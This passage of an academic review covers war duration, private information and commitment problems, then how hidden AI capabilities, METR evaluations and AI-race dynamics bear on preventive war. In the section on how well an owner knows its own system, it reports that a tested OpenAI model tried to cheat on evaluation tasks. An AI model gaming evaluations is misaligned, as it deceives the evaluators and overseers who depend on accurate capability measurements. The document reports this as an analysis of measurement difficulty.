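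In *Words of War*, Min (2025) measures momentum in a war by adding up the results of battles over the past 60 days, counting +1 for each win by the side that started the war and −1 for each win by its opponent. Every battle has the same weight, and about 47 percent of them come from the two world wars. Min prefers this to Weisiger's measure, which uses casualties, because leaders plan around battles and may accept heavy losses for an objective they value. But who won a battle can be a poor guide to what the battle revealed. The fall of Kiev in 1941 counts as a German victory, although the battle delayed the Germans and gave the Soviet Union time to prepare the defence of Moscow.

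Battles change the balance of power as well as revealing it. If B destroys a third of A's army, A has good reason to offer better terms even if it had judged B's strength perfectly before the battle. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would need battles that surprised one government but did little damage. A settlement may also come from removing a leader who had staked his position on victory. Weisiger found that new leaders without political ties to those who began the war were more likely to end it, and more likely to take office when it was going badly, especially in autocracies. But Weisiger treats replacing a leader as one way in which a state acts on new information.

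### How long a secret can keep a war going

One objection to explaining long wars by private information is that governments can exchange offers every day, so they should not need years to learn enough to settle. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, show that the reason governments take years to settle depends on what the private information is about.

Suppose first that B hides only how much it would lose by fighting. The prize is worth 100, and war is worth 40 to A whatever B's losses would be. B needs an offer of 50 if its losses would be small and 30 if they would be large. A might like to offer 30, but if B refuses, A will want to raise the offer to 50 the next day. Knowing this, B refuses 30 even if its losses would be large. A therefore gains almost nothing by holding out, and as the time between offers shrinks, the length of the war approaches zero. Economists call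 this the Coase conjecture, after a similar result about a seller who cannot commit to keeping prices high.

Hiding B's military strength also affects what A can expect from fighting. *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) gives formulas for this case, in which a war ends when the two sides agree or one collapses. Suppose fighting destroys 20 percent of the income from the prize, and future income loses value at 5 percent a year. A and a strong B each have about a 10 percent chance of collapsing in any year, while a weak B has a 39 percent chance. A thinks B is 80 percent likely to be weak.

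By the formulas, fighting to the end is worth 74 percent of the prize to A and 48 percent to a strong B, so no offer satisfies both. A will prefer to offer 48 percent only after it has lowered its estimate of the probability that B is weak to 12.5 percent. If A learned only from seeing B survive, reaching that estimate would take more than eight years. A also learns when B refuses a poor offer, because a weak B might have accepted it. But however fast A can make offers, the probability that a strong B is still fighting is at least 68 percent after one year and at least 46 percent after two.

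Baliga and Sjöström get this result even though accepted deals are binding. Fearon had argued in a 2013 paper that binding deals would make such wars short, but Fearon and Jin acknowledge that the paper did not treat that case correctly. If A can go back to war after B accepts, bargaining becomes harder still. By accepting a modest offer, B reveals its weakness, and A may then demand more. In Fearon and Jin's model, A soon stops making serious offers. The two sides then fight for a long time with no chance of a settlement, until B has survived long enough to convince A that B is strong. At that point A suddenly makes an offer that B is sure to accept.

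In Min's records, warring states negotiated on only 17 percent of 36,834 days of war, and about three-quarters of the 189 rounds of talks failed to end the fighting. Long silences between enemies are consistent with private information, but they are not good evidence for it, because states that do not trust each other would also have little to discuss.

Fearon and Jin's model predicts that a negotiated settlement is fairly likely early in a war, unlikely in the middle and likely again later. Slantchev's estimates imply that the chance that an ongoing war will end rises to a peak at about two-fifths of a war's median length and then falls. The two patterns do not strictly conflict, because his figures include wars that ended in military victory. But the type of curve he used cannot take a U shape, so his method could not have detected the pattern the model predicts.

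The theoretical result also limits which secrets could cause long wars. Fearon and Schub both suspect that governments misjudge an opponent's willingness to fight more often than they misjudge its forces. If willingness to fight means only that a government minds the losses of war less, such mistakes should produce crises and short wars. Long wars would then have to result from hidden military strength or some other cause.

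### Wars that continue because no deal would last

The main alternative explanation for long wars is a commitment problem. Suppose a peace deal now would give A 60 percent of the prize, but there is an even chance that B will later break the deal and leave A with 20 percent. The deal is then worth 40 percent to A on average. If fighting on is worth 45 percent, A will keep fighting even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is. More battles will not make a deal acceptable to A unless they leave B unable to break it.

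Weisiger argues in *Logics of War* (2013) that the most destructive wars come from mistrust and from fear of an opponent's growing power. In his account, leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually learn quickly that they were wrong, and with fairly little destruction. A theory of how long wars last has to explain cases as different as Austria's wars of 1866 and 1914. In 1866 a single battle, at Königgrätz, settled Austria's contest with Prussia, and the war ended in less than two months. The war Austria began in 1914 lasted more than four years.

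In *How Wars End* (2009), Reiter examines more than twenty decisions about ending or continuing wars, and argues that a state may pursue absolute victory if it fears that its enemy will break a peace agreement. One of his cases is Britain's refusal to seek terms after the fall of France in 1940. Britain was losing badly, so a theory in which bad results on the battlefield lead to concessions would have predicted that it would seek terms.

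Commitment problems cannot account for every war, since most of the 104 wars in Slantchev's data ended in gains or concessions rather than outright victory or defeat. They fit the very long wars, whose length his model underestimates, better than the typical war of a few months. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari instead explain both the start and the length of wars mainly by a mismatch between a side's military and political power.

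### Disputes that stop short of war

Researchers studying how long militarized disputes last have mostly examined questions other than uncertainty. Krustev (2006), in *Interdependence and the Duration of Militarized Conflict*, used a bargaining framework to argue that conflict costs trading partners more because they lose business while it lasts. His study does not test whether hidden strength prolongs disputes, because trade between two countries does not measure what either knows about the other's army.

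Metzger (2013), in *Conflict Dynamics in Militarized Interstate Disputes*, came closer to answering this question by asking whether governments look ahead when they make decisions in a dispute. She found that they look ahead more when the issue is less important, and that history influences their decisions more when the issue is highly important. She estimated the length of each confrontation together with that of the underlying claim, and used Krustev's model to show how ordinary duration models can give biased estimates. She measured how important the issue was, but not how much each side knew.

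*Time is on my side?* gives more direct evidence on learning. It compared early and late confrontations in the same dispute. If the two states learned something lasting about their relative strength from each confrontation, later ones should be shorter. They lasted longer, but only in disputes over territory. One possible reason is selection, as in the example of the 100 wars, because the disputes that were easy to settle never had a late confrontation. A few years of military change could also make the old lessons useless.

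### Only the conflicts that began are in the data

Selection affects all the evidence on war duration, because researchers can only measure the length of wars that broke out. Suppose wars have two causes, misjudged strength and commitment problems. Greater uncertainty would then produce more wars caused by misjudged strength and make each of them longer.

| | Wars from misjudged strength | Wars from commitment problems | Average length of all wars |
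|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 10, lasting 4 months | 10, lasting 30 months | 17 months |
| High uncertainty | 30, lasting 6 months | 10, lasting 30 months | 12 months |

Uncertainty could cause twenty more wars and lengthen each of them, yet still reduce the average length of wars, if the added wars were shorter than those with other causes. A duration study that could not separate the two kinds would then wrongly find that uncertainty shortens wars. Because of this bias, Slantchev's finding that uncertainty lengthens wars would be an underestimate, and a finding of no effect would be only weak evidence against the theory.

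Selection also affects how well parity measures uncertainty in wars. A weak state that fights a much stronger one probably has some advantage or determination that outsiders cannot see, as Lindsey argued about outnumbered fleets that chose battle. Wars between unequal states may therefore involve as much private information as wars between equals, even if unequal pairs of states generally involve less. In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado estimates that one side had ten times the other's military capacity in about a quarter of wars. He also finds that the aggressor's advantage was smaller in disputes that became wars than in those that did not.

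Ramos-Mercado doubts that ignorance of relative strength can explain such lopsided wars, since Argentina surely knew in 1982 that Britain was stronger. In his model, both sides know each other's military capacity but not whether the opponent is one of the rare states that will never compromise. A weak state can therefore win concessions by fighting on as if it were one of them. This is also private information, but about intentions rather than hidden forces.

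Comparisons between long and short wars therefore add little to the evidence on how wars start. They use parity as a measure of uncertainty, as Reed's study of onset did, and parity lengthens wars for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The studies by Weisiger and Min add more, because they follow events within each war and show that settlement becomes more likely after results that a government could learn from. This makes it more plausible that beliefs about strength matter to leaders, but it doesn't show that mistaken beliefs started the war. A state that attacked out of fear of a rising neighbour may also stop when it sees that it is losing.

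Bas and Schub's data on secret alliances could provide a more direct test, because they do not depend on two armies being equal. They estimate that pairs of states with mutual optimism had roughly 86 new disputes, enough for a rough comparison of lengths. The theory predicts that disputes should be more frequent among these pairs than among others, but should not last much longer after a secret ally joins the fighting, because the alliance is then no longer secret.

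## How far the findings apply to military advantages from AI

Secret treaties between great powers had almost disappeared by the Cold War, but a state could now gain hidden strength from artificial intelligence (AI). A system that finds flaws in an opponent's computer networks, or coordinates drones better than the opponent thinks possible, might do what a secret ally's army once did. Bas and Schub compared a secret ally to a secret weapon on three conditions: opponents do not know about it, the state has a reason to hide it, and the state expects to be able to use it. With AI, the state must also know how strong its new capability is, a condition that hardly arises with an ally's army.

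### What a rival can see

Much of the recent work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how visible progress is. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that AI has no counterpart to missile counts, because the important advances lie in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expects partial transparency. Governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, since a few very expensive factories make the most advanced chips. But they may not know who controls a data centre in a third country or what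 its chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

Espionage could reveal some of what a rival's AI can do. Brundage cites RAND experts' finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled state attackers. For similar reasons, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will be able to track technical developments inside American projects. It adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that the current kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know what an American system does today and still underestimate what later systems will do. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check these analysts' judgements about what spies can learn.

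A review of one company gives some idea of how much AI progress outsiders miss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It described three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders with only the published figure would have been roughly right about the pace but missed the latest few months. Anthropic invited this review, and a military project would presumably hide more.

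AI also differs from a secret treaty because rivals know about it. Hardly anyone knew about Austria-Hungary's alliance with Romania, but every major government knows that its rivals are working on AI. It cannot see how good their results are, just as Russia could not see how good the Japanese army was in 1904. A government that knows about a rival's programme will allow for it, and may overestimate its effect. Suppose A and B each have capabilities of 0.10, A thinks that B's AI adds another 0.05, and both know that A has no such system.

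| What B's AI really adds | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 |

Secrecy creates mutual optimism here only if B's system is better than A expects. If A has believed exaggerated claims about AI, it will be too pessimistic about its chances in a war. It should then accept less in a negotiation, but it may also be more afraid of what B will do next.

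### Reasons to hide it

A state has a strong reason to hide any capability that an opponent could counter. For example, an opponent that learns of a flaw in its networks can repair it. Fearon's essay in the collection lists measures that would work even for a state without AGI, such as disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, building decoys and choosing attack plans at random. Lindsey's model of military secrecy applies directly, because a state cannot prove what its AI system can do without helping its opponent prepare.

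Other capabilities lose little of their value when opponents know about them. A state with very many cheap drones, for example, may prefer to display them. Private companies do much of the leading work in AI, and they want to show customers what their systems can do. Kreps expects democracies to see some value in open testing, but expects resistance from states that are betting on a temporary lead.

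Some information about AI is kept secret for reasons unrelated to war. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful because, it said, the confidential details could help other AI developers. Similarly, in Kuo's account of secret alliances, states hid treaties because of their relations with other allies. Foreign governments cannot see the information Anthropic removed either, but nobody hid it to win a dispute. That would make it more useful for studying whether secrecy causes war than treaties such as those of 1859 and 1866, which the signatories may have kept secret because they were already planning to fight.

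### How well the owner knows its own system

The owner of a new AI system may not know how much military strength the system provides. In the first worked example, by contrast, B always knew whether it was weak or strong, and a government with a secret ally could count the ally's soldiers, even if it could not be sure that they would come.

METR's tests show the difficulty. They express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it trying to cheat on some tasks. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts (METR 2026).

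| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which the tests are reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as robust.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, even though the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal proportional increases in task length are not equal increases in difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is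 much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Newer tests have the same problem. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's later model without letting it first write out its reasoning. It could only place the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*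 (2026), argues that all such benchmarks overstate what models can do. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply.

These civilian tests mostly cover software, research and reasoning, without an enemy who adapts, and there is no accepted way to convert a time horizon into a chance of winning a war. METR is also an outside tester, so a developer may know more about its own model than METR does. But Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers shared METR's doubts about how to interpret the evidence on their own company's progress. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated the company's overall speed-up as about twofold. An army could learn more from exercises, but as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse an attack that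 has to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once.

An owner that does not know its own strength has no private information about it. This is closer to outcome uncertainty, which Bas and Schub associated with less conflict. Suppose B's chance of winning is 70 percent if its new AI system works and 40 percent if it does not, and the system has a 20 percent chance of working. If only B knows whether it works, then, as in the first worked example, A offers 30 and the risk of war is 20 percent. If neither side knows, both put B's chance of winning at 46 percent. War is then worth 36 to B, so A offers 36 and B accepts.

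This peaceful result requires B to recognise its own ignorance. If B's commanders are 90 percent sure that the system works, they put B's chance of winning at 67 percent and value war at 57. A still values war at 44. The two values add up to 101, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both sides, even though B has no secret evidence. Friedman finds that national security officials are overwhelmingly overconfident, so this is a realistic danger. The careers of developers and generals may also depend on the system, giving them another reason to believe in it.

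Bas and Schub found that uncertainty about a war's outcome is associated with peace, but Tchaouchev linked uncertainty about early cannons to more conflict. An untested AI system is more like an early cannon than a third state that might join either side, so Bas and Schub's finding may not apply to it.

### Using the advantage in a crisis

An ally with a standing army can help within weeks, but a laboratory breakthrough may take much longer to affect a war. Fearon gives the example of an AI system that produces brilliant ideas for drone swarms. Somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about training and organisation, often while departments want different things. Longer delays give an opponent more time to notice.

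A state can build software for attacking computer networks without a factory, but it has to trust the software. Brundage writes that developers do not yet know how to reliably understand or control their AI systems. A state that doubts whether its AI will follow instructions is like one that doubts whether a secret ally will fight, and in both cases the doubt should make it demand less from its opponent.

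Even if the system works, the advantage might be of little use against a nuclear-armed opponent. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which size and strength decide, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a much smaller population, economy and nuclear arsenal than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that leaves the opponent nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of untested steps would have to go right, and the opponent could respond by hiding weapons or finding new ways to deliver them. Fearon therefore considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike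 first.

In the bargaining model, nuclear risk raises the expected cost of war. If the cost to each side in the first worked example rises from 10 to 30, A risks the low offer only when it is more than 67 percent sure that B is weak, up from 40 percent. Hidden strength can still lead to war, but under a narrower range of A's beliefs.

Fearon bases his case on deterrence theory and historical examples, and he limits it to opponents with nuclear weapons and to interests they consider vital. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from anyone else, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The comparison between AI and secret allies is stronger for those conflicts.

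### When a fast gain is a commitment problem

A rival may also fight because it expects to fall behind, even if neither side is hiding its strength. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power are the mechanism shared by preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over issues that affect future bargaining power, such as control of the Golan Heights.

Newsroom America reports that the length of tasks the best AI models could complete doubled every four months by METR's original measure. At that pace, a state with a six-month lead over another would have systems that could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time were a year, the same lead would give a factor of only 1.4. A given lead therefore matters more when progress is faster, at least on these tests.

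Forecasts have also been poor. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that AI models' time horizon without written reasoning would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think GPT-6 Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A government that relied on such forecasts to decide how long it could safely wait would have been wrong by years.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a shift in power is most dangerous when a state can prepare it in secret. Openly building a decisive weapon would provoke an attack, and that threat deters a state from starting. A state that can build the weapon in secret may hope to finish it before its opponent finds out. The opponent knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

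In a simplified version of the argument, A holds 60 of a prize and B holds 40. B could give up 10 to build a new weapon that would let it take another 30 from A. A preventive war would destroy the programme and leave the original division in place, but A would lose 15 and B would lose 20. If A can see everything, it will attack as soon as B starts to arm, because it would keep 45 by attacking but only 30 by waiting. B would end up with 10 instead of the 40 it already has, so it does not build the weapon and there is no war.

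If A cannot see at all whether B is arming, peace is no longer stable, because B would arm if A never attacked, and A would attack if B always armed. In equilibrium, B arms half the time and A attacks two-thirds of the time, so half of A's attacks hit a state that was not arming. If A's losses from a preventive war were only 6, B would arm just a fifth of the time, but A would attack as often, so four in five attacks would hit a state that was not arming. This matches one of Debs and Monteiro's more surprising conclusions, that states are more likely to attack opponents that are not arming when preventive war is more effective.

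A can avoid this outcome with imperfect intelligence. If A has more than a 40 percent chance of discovering a programme and never raises a false alarm, B will not arm, so A has no reason to attack on suspicion.

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their model with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States acted on suspicions about Iraqi weapons programmes, and inspectors later found no active ones. The case fits the model well, but a single case cannot show how often the mechanism operates, and scholars have proposed many other explanations for the war.

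A low rate of false alarms may be the hardest part to achieve for AI. Large data centres are easy to see, but Brundage doubts that outward signs alone will show whether their chips are doing civilian or military work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that the two uses are often identical, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn a state's economic and military secrets. A government may therefore know how many data centres its rival has but not whether the rival is building a decisive weapon.

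In *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), Bas and Schub model states that have to estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, and keep revising these estimates. Earlier models assumed that states know in advance how power will change. Commitment problems still cause wars in Bas and Schub's model, but fewer than in the earlier ones, and a sudden advantage is less of a threat to peace.

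Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100, and a breakthrough raises A's chance of winning a war to 70 percent. War would cost A 10, so fighting now is worth 60 to it. Any later deal will give A a share equal to its chance of winning at that time, because B cannot bind itself to give more. If A is certain that its lead will vanish and its chance will drop back to 50 percent, waiting is worth only 50, so it fights now. If A thinks the lead is more likely to last than to vanish, waiting is worth more than 60 on average, so it does not fight.

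Bas and Schub report support for their model in tests on power shifts and interstate wars, so their evidence is broader than Debs and Monteiro's single case. But states in the model use the past to predict the future. Leaders have little experience to help them judge a power shift caused by AI, and the failed forecasts for GPT-6 Astra suggest that even specialists misjudge it.

The same reasoning is less reassuring when a state is falling behind. Suppose A and B are now equally likely to win a war, and A fears that a breakthrough by B will cut its own chance to 20 percent. Fighting now is worth 40 to A, and waiting is worth less than that once A thinks the breakthrough is more than one-third likely. Uncertainty therefore restrains A only while A considers the breakthrough fairly unlikely.

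The two models are compatible because they concern different kinds of ignorance. In Debs and Monteiro's model, one state knows whether it is arming but its rival does not, and this private information causes wars. In Bas and Schub's, neither side knows how far power will shift, and this shared uncertainty prevents some wars. A race for AI could involve both kinds of ignorance if a government conceals what its laboratories are doing but does not know what they will produce.

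### Recent research on AI and preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that make a preventive attack more or less attractive and applied them to three scenarios. In RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. Both judgements come from a theoretical framework. In the case they consider more likely, the attacker is the state that is ahead. Bas and Schub's 2017 tests give some reason to think that such states exploit their advantage less often than theory suggests.

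Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same work in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, arguing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Experts who explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become could therefore add to the danger. Karl Mueller makes the related argument in the RAND collection that even if AI will never allow a disarming first strike, a state might attack because it fears that its rival is close to being able to launch one.

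*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the United States government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought that the first state to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits Mueller's argument, but people who favour aggressive policies may also be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. The participants also knew that their mistakes would have no real consequences.

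A RAND paper, summarized in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, draws on past shifts in power between states. According to the paper, uncertainty about artificial general intelligence could strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking risks. History does not clearly support either possibility.

Kreps is optimistic about speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure about each other's progress, so fast development that rivals can observe would be safer than slow development in secret. Brundage considers speed itself dangerous, because competition leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Neither essay tests its argument. Debs and Monteiro's model supports Kreps on visibility, since opponents can deter a programme they can see, but it does not support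 her on speed. If the threat of attack does not stop a state from developing AI, perhaps because the economic benefits are too large, a rival watching a fast programme can see how little time is left to act.

Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed making this threat explicit, so that the prospect of an attack on its projects deters each great power from seeking dominance through AI. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that such a policy depends on good intelligence, because a state that cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one may attack both. Critics have suggested alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurance. In a 2026 paper, RAND proposes AGI Rideout, which would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against fast-changing AI weapons. *Equilibrium Strategies on the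 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared risks, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems, could give rivals a reason to cooperate. None of these proposals has a record of success or failure.

### Why the 1.6-point estimate is not a forecast

Bas and Schub estimate that mutual optimism raises the annual risk of a dispute by 1.6 percentage points, but this figure can't be applied precisely to a secret AI breakthrough. Their main sample ends in 1923, so it contains no nuclear-armed states. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons turned wrestling matches into auctions, military strength now affects bargaining differently than it did then. The satellite study runs to 2010, but few of its pairs consisted of two nuclear powers. Bas and Schub's estimate also concerns disputes, most of which never became wars, while the literature on AI is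 mainly about wars.

The hidden strength in the sample came from secret alliances, which conceal a third state's hostility as well as its army, whereas secrecy about an AI system conceals only its capabilities. Bas and Schub could also look up the size of each ally in the CINC data. Those data do not cover software, so a researcher calculating the same score for AI would have to make up the most important number, the strength that the AI adds.

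Even if AI worked exactly like a secret ally, it would not change the chance of a dispute by a fixed number of percentage points. In Bas and Schub's model, a secret ally multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 1.6, so the change in percentage points depends on how likely a dispute already was.

| Annual risk without mutual optimism | Annual risk with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.06 points |
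| 2.7% | 4.3% | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 29% | 9 points |

The 1.6-point figure is for an average pair in the original sample. To apply it to a present-day rivalry, a forecaster would have to decide which row the rivalry belongs in and explain why the same multiplier should hold. The published interval covers only chance error within that sample, so it does not help with this. The effect could even be reversed if a rival overrates the AI system or if the system's owner knows it is untested.
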